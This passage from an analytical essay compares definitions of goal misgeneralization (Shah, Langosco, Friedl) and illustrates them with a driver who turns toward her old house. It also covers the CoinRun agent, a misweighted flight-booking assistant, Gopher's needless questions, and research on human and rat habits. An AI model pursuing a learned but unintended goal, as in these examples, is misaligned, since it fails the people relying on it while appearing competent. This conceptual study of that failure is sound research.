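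Shah and colleagues' approach gives the same result. They require behaviour that is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal, meaning that it performs well at the other goal. Someone trying to reach the old house would have succeeded on only 3 of the 20 trips. Suppose a driver aiming for either house has a 15 per cent chance of ending up at the other. Then the 20 trips are about 35 billion times more likely if she was aiming for the new house throughout than if she was aiming for the old one.

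The CoinRun agent also succeeds sometimes, when it gets the coin. But Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was mostly bumping into coins on its way to the end. The driver's 17 good evenings can't be luck of this kind, because a routine that always turned left at the junction would never take her to the new house.

Averaging over all 20 evenings may be unfair, because it includes evenings when nothing was likely to go wrong. Suppose she was preoccupied on 4 of the evenings and made all three errors then. Her average on those 4 evenings is only 0.25, which seems low. We shouldn't select evenings because she went wrong on them, since any policy that ever fails would then have a low average. Preoccupation is a fairer criterion because we could identify those evenings before she reached the junction.

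This narrower reading strengthens the case for goal misgeneralization, but it also changes what counts as the new situation. She must have driven home preoccupied hundreds of times in six years, so only the address was new, and she coped with that on the other 16 evenings. Her learning failed to carry over only to the combination of preoccupation and a new address.

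## Whether the person was able to do the right thing

Most people would say the driver who has moved could have gone to the new house, since she does it on most evenings. It is less clear whether she could have done it while thinking about a meeting. Her error looks more like goal misgeneralization if she could, and more like a capability failure if she couldn't.

### What counts as a capability

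Shah and colleagues acknowledge that "capability" is hard to define for neural networks, and they offer a provisional definition. A system is capable of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, relative to how long it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording its instructions or training it briefly on a little data. A system can therefore have a capability that it isn't showing. This matters because they call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system was capable of achieving the intended goal.

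Shah and colleagues give the simple example of a flight-booking assistant that learned the wrong weights for price, stops and night travel. They say that what quick tuning would mean here is a "thorny question", and assume that someone can change the three weights directly. With Alice's real weights, the assistant would book the flights she wants, so it was capable of the intended goal and they count its failure as goal misgeneralization. It is also capable of always choosing the most expensive flight, which it would do with weights of 1, 0 and 0.

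The assistant cannot reliably choose the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because it records only whether any part of a journey is at night. If two journeys have the same price and number of stops, one with a night flight and a day flight gets the same score as one with two night flights, whatever the weights. The assistant also cannot favor a middle price, although it has all the prices. If three flights differ only in price, at 4, 6 and 8 units, it picks the flight at 4 when the weight on price is negative and the one at 8 when the weight is positive, and all three tie when the weight is zero. A system can therefore lack a capability because it is missing information or because it has no way to use the information it has.

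Langosco and colleagues don't require the intended goal to be achievable, so their definition can classify a case differently from that of Shah's group. Suppose Alice had wanted the fewest daytime flights, and the assistant had predicted her past choices correctly and then booked a series of expensive night flights. Shah's group would call this a capability failure, because no weights could have given her what she wanted. Langosco's group wrote their definition for reinforcement learning, but if we apply it here, the same bookings could count as goal misgeneralization, because they served the intended goal badly and looked like the competent pursuit of another.

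The difference might matter even for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". If so, someone using the stricter definition would have to find out how quickly the agent could learn to recognise it. Langosco and colleagues don't have to, since they say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward.

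*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a different notion of capability. The paper is about getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. It calls an agent robustly capable if the agent follows the best possible policy for a given goal however its circumstances change. In one example, a system that answers questions about the weather learns that its wind gauge has jammed at zero. If the system is robustly capable, it stops reporting calm weather and estimates the wind from its other measurements or from typical conditions.

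Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires an agent to be robustly capable at the intended goal in the training situations. In the new situations, the agent must be robustly capable at some other goal and do very badly by the intended one. The definition doesn't require that the agent could have pursued the intended goal there. They couldn't add this condition using their own notion of capability, because an agent that is robustly capable at the intended goal is already doing as well as possible by it. Shah's group counts a system as capable of something if it would do it after a little tuning, even if it doesn't do it now.

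### Reminding the driver

If a passenger said "Moved!" just as the driver reached for the indicator, the driver would probably go to the new house. That one-word reminder is very quick tuning compared with the directions or practice trips a stranger would need.

The word can't give away the answer, though. "Right!" would get even a stranger round the corner. "Moved!" might stop her brother from turning left if he knew only the old house, but it wouldn't get him to the new one. It works for the driver because she already knows everything else. "Shop!" would work the same way in the errand case.

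By Shah and colleagues' definition, the driver was capable of reaching the new house, so their extra condition doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues don't need the reminder test, and by their definition the slip counts as goal misgeneralization if her drive that evening was directed at a goal. The slip also fits Friedl and colleagues' definition if we look at that evening alone and aren't too strict about what counts as the best possible driving, but not if we include the evenings when she drove straight to the new house.

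Amaya gives a similar explanation of why a reminder works. He says Mehserle, the police officer who drew his gun instead of his taser, had the relevant information, but it didn't become active in time.

A reminder wouldn't help much in the Stroop task, because people are already trying to name the ink colour. Amaya notes that even people who know that the printed word interferes still make mistakes or at least slow down. This looks like a real limit on what people can do, even if the only effect is sometimes a short delay, whereas the driver wasn't trying and failing to turn right.

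But the reminder has to come at the right time. Amaya also says that reminding people in advance how to carry out their intention correctly hardly helps, and that retraining or a physical barrier works much better. In the Oakland case, instructors had warned officers about confusing the two weapons. They told them to carry the weapons on opposite sides or to set up the taser for the weaker hand, and Mehserle had his on opposite sides that night. However, officers got one of two belt arrangements at random at the start of each shift, so they couldn't develop a reliable new routine. One case can't show how well warnings work in general, but this one suggests that people can know about a possible slip and still not notice it as it begins.

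A language model can also fail to follow an instruction it already has. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6", in which the model asked the user for the value of each letter. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, and the prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. They treat this as goal misgeneralization, in which the model learned the unintended goal of asking at least one question before answering. Rewording a prompt counts as tuning, so adding an example with no unknowns might have been enough to fix the error.

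The driver's routine, considered separately, does less well on the reminder test because it can't make use of the word "Moved!", which works by getting her to stop following it. Amaya points out that learning that a routine is inappropriate doesn't remove the disposition to follow it. Only practising the new turn can tune the routine, and that may take at least as long as learning it from scratch. This makes it harder to call the moved-house case goal misgeneralization. The routine was the part that most clearly failed to generalize, but the intended goal may not have been within its reach, as one definition requires. It could still qualify under either of the other two definitions.

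### A fraction of a second

People can sometimes do the right thing without a reminder if they have enough time. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) tested this by teaching 22 people to press a particular key for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Everyone took part in two conditions, with different symbols in each. In one, they practised for four days and completed 4,000 trials, responding as fast as they could. In the other, they practised only until they could respond accurately.

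The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Participants practiced the new arrangement with no time limit until they got each symbol right five times in a row. This took an average of 44 trials after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, four days of practice had not produced a habit.

But a habit did show up when participants had to respond quickly. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. Hardwick and colleagues varied how long people had to prepare by showing the symbol at a random time up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people were guessing. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practiced for four days pressed the old key for the swapped symbols more often than chance. With more time, they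 increasingly pressed the right one. After minimal practice, there was no such rise in old responses.

The explanation Hardwick and colleagues propose is that the old response is ready first and the new one replaces it a little later. When the final tone comes, the person makes whichever response is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that at some moment the old response is ready on 90 per cent of trials and the new one on 40 per cent. If the two are independent, the person makes the old response on 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, of trials. A little later, when the new response is ready on 95 per cent of trials, the person makes the old one on at most 5 per cent. A model with this structure fitted the results of 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit.

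In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days. They were more likely to press the old key under time pressure than people who had practised for four days, and they needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement. The correct response to a swapped symbol was not significantly slower than after four days. Hardwick and colleagues think the extra practice mainly made the old response ready sooner, rather than harder to override, which left more time for people to make it before the correct one was ready. People also tended to hurry while learning the new arrangement, without being asked to.

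*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of preparation time in 28 people after six days of training. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, participants were right on 64 per cent of trials where the correct response had changed and 89 per cent where it had not. The gap narrowed when they had more time. There were only two possible responses, so a wrong guess looked the same as a habitual response. The experiment also had no group with minimal practice.

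In a companion experiment, Rafei and colleagues told 29 other people to stop responding to some of the pictures. Extra time made much less difference, and even when they had the least time, these people held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have. Time pressure may therefore matter more when people have to choose between two responses than when they have to withhold one. A driver at a junction has to choose, so that situation is closer to the experiments with swapped responses.

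More time doesn't always completely remove the effect of practice. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes work by Martínez-López and colleagues in which heavily trained people could give the new response but took longer than people with minimal training.

A person may be unable to do something in half a second that is easy in a whole one. This doesn't explain the moved-house case very well, because the driver had far longer than half a second as she approached the junction. A smaller result from the study by Hardwick and colleagues is more relevant to her. Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare, people were still more likely to press the old key after four days of practice than after minimal practice. They had enough time to get it right, and usually did. The researchers' model allows for occasional lapses like these. They also suggest that being busy with another task could reveal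 a habit as time pressure does, but they didn't test this.

### Is remembering in time an ability?

The reminder test understates the case for calling the driver's error a capability failure. To get home, she has to know the way, be able to drive, and have her intention in mind when she reaches the junction. The passenger supplied the last of these by reminding her. Similarly, a man who gets up at six whenever someone phones him can get out of bed, but we wouldn't say that he can wake himself at six.

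Some of what Amaya says supports this, although he insists that people who slip normally have the skills they need. He describes bringing relevant information to mind as demanding, and says that people easily fail at it when they are distracted or short of time. Something that takes effort and gets worse under load looks a lot like an ability. It matters little for this argument whether the intention faded or remained but failed to control what she did.

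One can even make the argument using the definition from Shah and colleagues. Suppose the task is to drive straight to the new house, without help, while thinking about a meeting. In the earlier example, the driver was preoccupied on 4 of her first 20 evenings and managed this only once. Suppose also that a reminder at breakfast would hardly improve her chances. Weeks of practice on the new route probably would, but a newcomer to the town might learn to drive it absent-mindedly just as fast. By that comparison, she isn't capable of the task. She can still be capable of driving to the new house under other conditions, because the definition always refers to a particular task in a particular setting.

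Any failure can be called a lack of capability if it is described narrowly enough. We could say that the CoinRun agent was incapable of going for a coin in the middle of a level without further training, or that the flight-booking assistant was incapable of pleasing Alice with the weights it had. If every failure counted as a lack of capability, none could meet the condition that Shah and colleagues set, and goal misgeneralization would not exist. They clearly didn't intend that, since they allow for tuning precisely so that a system can count as capable of something it fails to do.

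I don't think this reply settles the matter, because it shows only that one lapse doesn't prove a capability is missing. Remembering in time could still be a capability that some people lack, and we could look for evidence of this in what else they forget. If the driver also forgets to post letters, return calls and take her medicine whenever she is busy, she probably has a general difficulty remembering what she intends to do, and it would be reasonable to call her wrong turns capability failures. If she does all those things reliably and goes wrong only at this junction, the old route is a much better explanation. Either result is possible, so this test doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization by definition.

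For most people who slip, the second result seems more likely. Amaya calls slips "island mistakes" because there is normally no wider confusion behind them. The driver who goes to the old house now and then probably has no wider confusion either, and it is more natural to say that she failed to use an ability than that she lacked one.

The errand case depends more heavily on remembering. The driver who has moved will eventually turn right out of habit, without having to remember anything at the junction. The driver with an errand can't rely on habit, because stopping at the shop would be wrong on most evenings, so she will always have to remember each errand when it comes up. If she keeps failing to do so, there is a better case for saying that she lacks a capability, even though she could find the shop while thinking about almost anything else.

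## Whether the driver aims at the old house or repeats the old route

When the driver who has moved turns left at the junction, she may be choosing her turns because they lead to the old house, or she may just be repeating the turns she has made for six years, which happen to end there. A passenger couldn't tell which. The difference matters because Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the behaviour looks directed at a goal, and their formal definition includes a way to check this.

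### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops the method from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people can explain the same thing mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and that one explanation is often much easier. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. For a thermostat, "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that picks moves using a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of that network than the list.

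A system can be described as an agent, by the goal it pursues, or as a device, by how it responds to its inputs. The AlphaGo network only reacts to board positions, but it makes sense to call it an agent because the choice of label depends on which description works better.

To choose between the labels, the observer first gives them equal probability, then works out how likely each one made the behaviour. There are many possible agents and many possible devices, so each side of the comparison is a weighted average. Langosco and colleagues write the two averages as

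p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) × p_agt(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) × p_dev(τ | d)

Here τ is a trajectory, R is a possible goal (strictly, a reward function) and d is a possible device. The weight η is how plausible the observer finds a goal or device before seeing the trajectory, and the weights in each line add up to 1. The first line, the agent mixture, is the weighted average of how likely someone pursuing each goal would be to produce the trajectory. The second line, the device mixture, is the same average for devices.

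Besides low reward, Definition 2.1 in their paper requires p_agt(τ) to be greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the trajectories that the policy produces in the new environment. For a driver who goes wrong only on some evenings, that average would include the evenings when the driver takes the right route, so the rest of this discussion covers a single evening. If the agent mixture gives the trajectory the higher probability, the observer can also estimate which goal the system was pursuing by multiplying each goal's weight by the trajectory's probability under that goal.

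Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent was trying to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices chose a direction using only their last move and the contents of the cell in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classified it as a device. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the method still classified it as an agent, with odds of nearly 100,000 to one, because reaching the balloon at all was hard.

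In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one before it arrived. A device explained this path better than an agent if the observer assumed that goals never change, but an agent explained it much better if the observer assumed that agents occasionally switch goals. The driver's route is similar, since she drives to the old house and then, after noticing, to the new one. An observer who allows for switching would probably conclude that she wanted to go to the old house and changed her mind. Her denying this wouldn't affect the conclusion, because the method uses only behaviour.

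### A goal that has moved

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They constructed the trajectories by rule instead of taking them from trained agents. First they fixed a start and a goal, as if a policy had trained with those two positions. Then they drew a random start and a random goal for each run and built four types of trajectory:

- **In-distribution:** the shortest path from the random start to the fixed goal, which is still the intended one.
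- **Goal misgeneralization:** the shortest path from the random start to the fixed goal, although the intended goal is now somewhere else.
- **Capability failure:** 50 steps in random directions from the random start. If this walk ever crosses the shortest path between the fixed start and the fixed goal, it follows that path to the goal.
- **Robust:** the shortest path from the random start to the intended goal, wherever it now is.

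The results were as follows, with the two middle columns giving negative logarithms of probabilities.

| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better explanation. If these are natural logarithms, as in the paper by Orseau and colleagues, 14.1 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1.3 million, and 30 to about 1 in 11 trillion. Both are tiny because any particular path is improbable, and longer paths are usually even less probable, so the gap within a row matters more than the size of either number. For goal misgeneralization, that gap favours an agent by about 8 million to one. For the capability failure, the published probability of 0.0674 favours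 a device by about 14 to one.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the test seems to have picked up aimless wandering rather than the memorised path that was supposed to explain the result. A sequence of 50 moves chosen at random from four directions has a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, which is 69.3 on this scale. The device mixture therefore did about as well as random guessing, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got nearly the same result when their triangle moved at random for 100 steps.

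If this policy began at its old start instead of a random one, it would follow its memorised path straight to the old goal, just as a policy aiming for that goal might. The test uses only trajectories, so it would have to classify both policies the same way. It would almost certainly classify them as "agent", because the devices in this experiment detect only whether the square they are facing is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and could not store an instruction such as "left at the third junction".

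The driver is in this position because she sets out from the same office as always. The old house is where her goal used to be, which fits the trajectory for goal misgeneralization. But she has also made the same turns for six years, and the policy in the capability failure had only memorised a path. That policy failed because the researchers started it somewhere else, whereas she stays on the path she knows.

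### Twenty junctions

A small example shows the effect of the choice of devices. Suppose the drive to the old house has 20 junctions with three possible exits at each, and the observer can think of 100 places she might be going. If all 100 are equally plausible and she drives perfectly, the agent mixture gives her route a probability of about 1/100. A device with arbitrary responses is equally likely to take any combination of turns, so its probability of producing this one is 3⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. The route is therefore roughly 35 million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device.

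But the turns aren't arbitrary if she has made them on about 1,500 evenings. The observer could treat the usual drive home as one of 100 routines she might be following, and give it a weight of 1/100. Describing her as following a routine is then about as simple as describing her as an agent, as with the thermostat. Both descriptions reproduce all 20 turns equally reliably, so they are now about equally well supported.

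Giving the routine this much weight is fair, because the devices used by Orseau and colleagues also learn from repetition. If someone has taken one of three options on all N earlier visits to a situation, the device mixture predicts that they will take it again with probability (N + 1)/(N + 3). If each junction counts as a separate situation, then after 1,500 identical evenings the mixture would assign a probability of about 97 per cent to the driver making all 20 of the usual turns the next evening, without any reference to the driver's destination.

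One could try to avoid choosing the weights by hand by using a prior based on description length, which Orseau and colleagues discuss. Each extra bit in a description halves its weight. Picking out one of 100 destinations takes fewer than 7 bits, while writing down 20 arbitrary turns takes about 32, so this prior again seems to favour the agent. However, for someone who already has the route stored, "the usual way home" is as short as "the old house".

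The agent explanation also assumes that the driver knows the roads, but its prior isn't lowered for that assumption. Orseau and colleagues warn that, with one kind of prior, this could make everything look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the length of each goal's description. In the example, that would reduce each destination's weight from 1/100 to 1/10,000, and the routine would be favored by 100 to one. They present agency as relative to an observer's knowledge and biases, so they would presumably accept that two sensible observers can disagree about the driver.

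The observers might come to agree if the road changed, but more evenings on the same road won't help. Suppose roadworks close a street on the old route and send her through five junctions where she has no practised response. If she was heading for the old house and picks the best turn 9 times out of 10, she has a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, probability of getting all five right. If she was only running the routine and guesses among three options at each junction, the probability is (1/3)⁵, or 0.004. Five correct turns would therefore favour the explanation that she was heading for the house by about 143 to one. Only two correct turns would favour the routine by about 41 to one, assuming that a driver heading for the house is equally likely to make either wrong turn.

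If an observer had made goals twice as long to describe, even five correct turns would give odds of only 1.4 to one in favour of an agent. A real closure would also be a rather poor experiment, because a barrier across the road tends to make people pay attention. The driver might remember that she has moved and go to the new house, which would show that the interruption worked but not what she had been doing before it.

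The result would also depend on how people remember routes. Bock, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Choice between decision-making strategies in human route-following*, distinguish remembering a list of turns from remembering what to do at each landmark, such as turning left at the drug store. They tested the first strategy alone with routes on which every intersection looked alike, and the second alone with routes on which the landmarks changed order between trips. On a detour, a driver who remembered a list might make the next turn on it at the first unfamiliar junction, while a driver who relied on landmarks wouldn't know where to turn until she saw one she recognized.

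*Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* adds a third method, in which people turn towards a landmark. A driver who steers by a church tower near the old house could handle the detour well without aiming for the house.

People seem to remember more than separate pairs of landmarks and turns. In the experiments in *This Place Looks Familiar*, people following new routes in virtual environments could tell identical-looking intersections apart because they remembered the order in which they had passed the landmarks. The paper suggests that they link each place to a turn and then to the next place. Someone with this kind of memory could leave the route at a barrier and look for the next familiar corner. She would be aiming only a few streets ahead, but on a short detour this would look the same as aiming for the house.

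### Rats in a cross-shaped maze

Psychologists have run a cleaner version of this test on rats since the 1940s. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces it to a dispute between Edward Tolman, who thought animals learn where things are, and Clark Hull, who thought they learn to respond to stimuli. In the version most relevant to the driver, a rat always enters a cross-shaped maze from the same arm, say the south, and always finds food in the same side arm, say the west. It could learn either to go to the west arm or to turn left. To find out which, the experimenter starts it from the north. The rat counts as a place learner if it goes to the west arm and as a response learner if it turns left, into the east arm.

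This is close to the distinction between agents and devices, and the changed start serves the same purpose as the road closure. The two learners also resemble the trajectories that Langosco and colleagues constructed. Like the policy in their capability failure, the response learner has learned something that doesn't work from its new starting point, although it repeats its usual turn instead of moving at random. If the experimenter had also moved the food, the place learner would have gone to where the food used to be.

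The best-known study is Packard and McGaugh's *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine* (1996). Their rats had four trials a day for 14 days, plus single test trials from the opposite start on Days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each test, the researchers injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily shuts down the tissue it reaches. The injections went into either the hippocampus or part of the caudate nucleus, on both sides of the brain.

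On Day 8, after 28 training trials, the rats that received salt water went to the place where the food had been. On Day 16, after 56 trials, they made the turn they had practised. Lidocaine in the hippocampus removed the preference for the place on Day 8 but left the practised turn intact on Day 16. Rats that received lidocaine in the caudate nucleus went to the place on both days.

The Day 16 results are the most useful for thinking about the driver. The rats without a working hippocampus still made their usual turn, so a well-practised trip does not require the part of the brain that place learning seems to need. But the rats without a working caudate nucleus still went to the right place after 56 trials, when untreated rats no longer did, so they had not forgotten where the food was. In the encyclopedia article *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes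 this memory as "un-masked" when the drug blocks the other system. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005) likewise found both strong place learning and strong response learning in well-trained rats.

The driver could therefore know where the old house is and still be repeating the old route. She could presumably point to the house if asked, but that wouldn't show that its location was guiding her when she turned left.

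A separate experiment gives a better idea of how common the shift is. In *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, Asem and Holland gave 16 rats two food-rewarded trials a day. On their first test, after four or eight days, 12 were place learners. On their last, after 40 days, 13 were response learners. If the rats had chosen at random, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of at least 12 place learners on the first test and about a 1 per cent chance of at least 13 response learners on the last.

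These figures are good evidence about the group but weaker evidence about any one rat. The test classifies every rat as a place learner or a response learner, even one that is guessing. If both kinds of learner follow their strategy 9 times out of 10, a single choice favours one explanation by only 9 to 1.

More practice doesn't always make rats more likely to repeat the turn, either. Asem and Holland also filled the maze with water and had rats swim to a hidden platform. After only two training sessions, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another repeated the turn. By the end of long training, 21 of 24 rats went to the place where they had learned to find the platform. Asem and Holland suggest that having to escape from water may provoke automatic movements, which a successful escape then quickly reinforces.

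*Glutamate infused posttraining into the hippocampus or caudate-putamen* (Packard, 1999) used much the same maze and training schedule as the 1996 study, and untreated rats showed much the same shift. But rats given glutamate in the hippocampus after early training sessions still went to the place on the later test, while rats given it in the caudate were already repeating the turn on the earlier one. So there is no fixed number of trials after which a route becomes a habit.

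Many features of a commute make it more likely that the driver is repeating the old route. She had made about 1,500 trips from one starting point, compared with 56 trials for the rats. Goodman also reports that rats learn responses faster when trials are 15 to 30 minutes apart than when they are 30 seconds apart, and the driver's trips were a day apart. Stress also makes rats rely more on learned responses, which might matter if the driver was worrying about the meeting.

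Other features of the case favour the idea that the driver aims at the old house. Mazes surrounded by plenty of visible objects encourage place learning, and towns have far more to look at than laboratories. Over six years, she must have driven to the old house from shops, stations and friends' homes. No single series of turns would have worked for all those trips, so she must have learned where the house was. Goodman mentions a study in which rats that had to solve a memory problem throughout training didn't shift to repeating the turn at all. If people are similar, a driver who was always preoccupied on the way home might have been slower to acquire the routine, although preoccupation is what later triggers it.

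The driver's error is also a slip because she intended to go to her new address, whereas the rats had no intention that competed with their training. Her trip that evening resembled a training trial more than a test, because she set out from her usual starting point. From there, both place learning and response learning would have led her to the old house.

### People who know a better way

Experiments with people usually ask whether someone who has learned a route can leave it when there is a better way. In one task from *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut*, 116 people learned a route through a virtual environment and then had to find a shorter way to its end. Fifty found one of the two shortest routes, but 13 followed the learned route again, and 18 took much longer ones. Evidently people can learn very different things about an area from the same route. But they were deliberately looking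 for a shortcut, so the results indicate what they could work out when they paid attention, which may have little to do with what guides them when they don't.

Tolman and his colleagues reported in 1946 that rats could find a shortcut after the experimenters blocked their usual corridor. But a light hung above the food, so the rats could have run towards the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the experiment with people in a virtual maze. People did not choose the corridor that led most directly to the goal when the goal had no distinctive cue near it. This suggests that someone can reliably reach a place by following a route without knowing which direction it lies in. The same may not be true of a driver who lived in the place for six years.

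*Stress affects navigation strategies in immersive virtual reality* is the closest of these studies to a capture error, because it looks at when people stop using knowledge they have. The researchers split people into two groups by how accurately they could point to places. The 24 people in the more accurate group took fewer shortcuts under time pressure than without it, even though they were free to leave the route they had learned. The less accurate group took about as many as before, perhaps because they had less of a mental map to stop using. So people may fall back on a learned route even when they know enough to take a shorter one.

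The study makes it more plausible that the driver was repeating a route, but it doesn't establish that she was. Being under time pressure is different from thinking about a meeting. The learned route in the study also still led people to the right place, just over a longer distance, whereas the driver's old route takes her to a house where she no longer lives.

*Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* reports that brain imaging also links response learning in people to the dorsal striatum, a region that includes much of the caudate nucleus. That makes the comparison with rats more reasonable. But we can't tell from this evidence which system was in control when a particular driver turned left one evening, and researchers are unlikely to test that with lidocaine injections, as they can in rats.

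A slip from an unusual starting point would be better evidence that the driver aims at the old house. Suppose she had left a dentist's surgery on the other side of town and found herself outside the old house after a series of turns she had never made before. A practised route would not easily explain that, except perhaps for the last few streets. Slips only on the usual way home from work would fit a routine better, though they wouldn't prove it, since she drives that way most often.

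Langosco and colleagues concede that their division into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive, and give systems of several agents as an example that doesn't fit naturally. A person with a routine may be another. She could choose to go home, make the turns by habit, and take deliberate control whenever something unexpected happened. She would then be acting partly as an agent and partly as a device, which a single classification of the whole trajectory would hide.

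The distinction matters less in the errand case. The driver who forgets the shop does want to get home that evening, so an observer who says she was heading there is right about one of her goals. Her error is missing the stop at the shop, whether she was aiming for the house or repeating the usual turns.

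## Whether habits have goals

A driver can end up at the old house without having had the goal of going there. This doesn't matter for the definition used by Shah and colleagues, which requires only behaviour that does well at a goal, not an inner representation of it. For their examples, they also looked for a nontrivial task on which the system scored close to the best possible.

Psychologists, however, want to know what caused the behaviour. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) distinguishes habits that depend on a goal from habits that are merely aligned with one. Always reaching for the seatbelt on getting into a car makes a person safer, so the habit is aligned with safety, but the person needn't think about safety each time, even unconsciously. Shah and colleagues' test can detect this kind of alignment, but not whether a goal influenced the behaviour.

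### The professor at the closed door

*Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (Kruglanski and Szumowska, 2020) gives the best-known example in this debate. A professor walks to his office building, perhaps thinking about a research project, and tries to go in through the door he has used for years, though he knows it recently closed for renovations. When he realises his mistake, he turns towards a door that is still open.

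This is a capture error, and it resembles the moved-house case because a lasting change has made the old routine useless and the person knows about it. Discover Magazine's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* explains the same dispute using the example of a driver who wants to go shopping across town but arrives at work.

Kruglanski and Szumowska think all behaviour has a goal. As Wood and colleagues describe this view, the professor still had a residual goal of using the old entrance, which overrode his goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues think the familiar sights of the campus brought the usual path to mind, and he followed it without any goal of using the old entrance. He began to pursue a goal consciously only when he met the barrier.

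How we classify the error also depends on how we describe the professor's goal. By Shah and colleagues' standard, "use the old entrance" doesn't fit his behaviour, because the door was closed and he never got through it, but "walk to the old entrance" does. He presumably also wanted to get to his office throughout, and if we judge him by that goal alone, he pursued the right goal inefficiently. His error looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal only if we describe his goal in terms of which door to use.

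### What habits respond to

If a habit depends on a goal, it should change when the goal becomes less valuable or when the behaviour stops achieving it. Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that habits do change in both cases, although more slowly than less practised behaviour. They attribute the delay to people paying less attention to the consequences of what they do automatically. When a habit continues long after it stops serving its original goal, they suspect that it now serves a different one.

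The usual test for this is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains an animal or person to do something for a reward, then makes the reward worthless (for example, by letting a rat eat its fill) and checks whether the behaviour continues. Rats with extensive training often carry on, but experiments with people have had mixed results.

*Kicking the habit* (De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) argues that such a test is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets an outcome that might control the behaviour. Suppose someone in an experiment presses a key for sweets but mainly wants to do well at the task. If the sweets became worthless, that person would still have their main reason to press the key.

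This objection works quite well against one of the studies that Wood and colleagues rely on, in which researchers gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a weak habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more if it was fresh, while people with a strong habit also ate the stale popcorn, although they said they disliked it. When the researchers repeated the study in a darkened meeting room with music videos, even people with a strong cinema habit ate more if the popcorn was fresh.

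De Houwer has suggested that people with the strong habit valued popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues reply that those people would then have said they liked the stale popcorn more. But a person can enjoy having popcorn during a film without enjoying that particular popcorn. De Houwer's suggestion also explains the result in the meeting room, since nobody there was at the cinema.

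A study of carrots and M&Ms is harder to explain this way. Hungry participants learned to choose carrots when they saw an abstract image, and some practised this much more than others. They then chose between carrots and M&Ms. Those with extensive practice were more likely to choose carrots when the image was on the screen than when it was absent, while those with little practice tended to take the M&Ms either way. An arbitrary image seems unlikely to make anyone value carrots more, so the result favours a direct link between the image and the choice.

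Research on runners points the same way. Frequent runners recognised words such as "jogging" faster after researchers flashed the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice. Flashing their own reasons for running had no such effect. Occasional runners showed the opposite pattern, recognising the words faster after their reasons were flashed. However, this is evidence about which thoughts come to mind quickly, and the task did not require anyone to go running.

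Wood and colleagues report that moving house often breaks habits, as one would expect if familiar surroundings trigger them. But whether a particular habit breaks depends mainly on whether its own surroundings have changed. In a study of students who transferred to a new university, strong exercise habits broke down when the students had to exercise in a different sort of place. When the place was similar, such as an indoor track at both universities, the habits survived regardless of the students' intentions. The driver has new surroundings at breakfast, but her office, the first two miles and the junction are the same, so her old route home is one of the habits that moving house is least likely to disturb.

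### Could any experiment refute the goal view?

Wood and colleagues argue that the goal view is impossible to refute, because a defender can always propose another goal for a habit, however many experimenters rule out. They add that De Houwer, who favours explanations in terms of goals, has acknowledged this problem.

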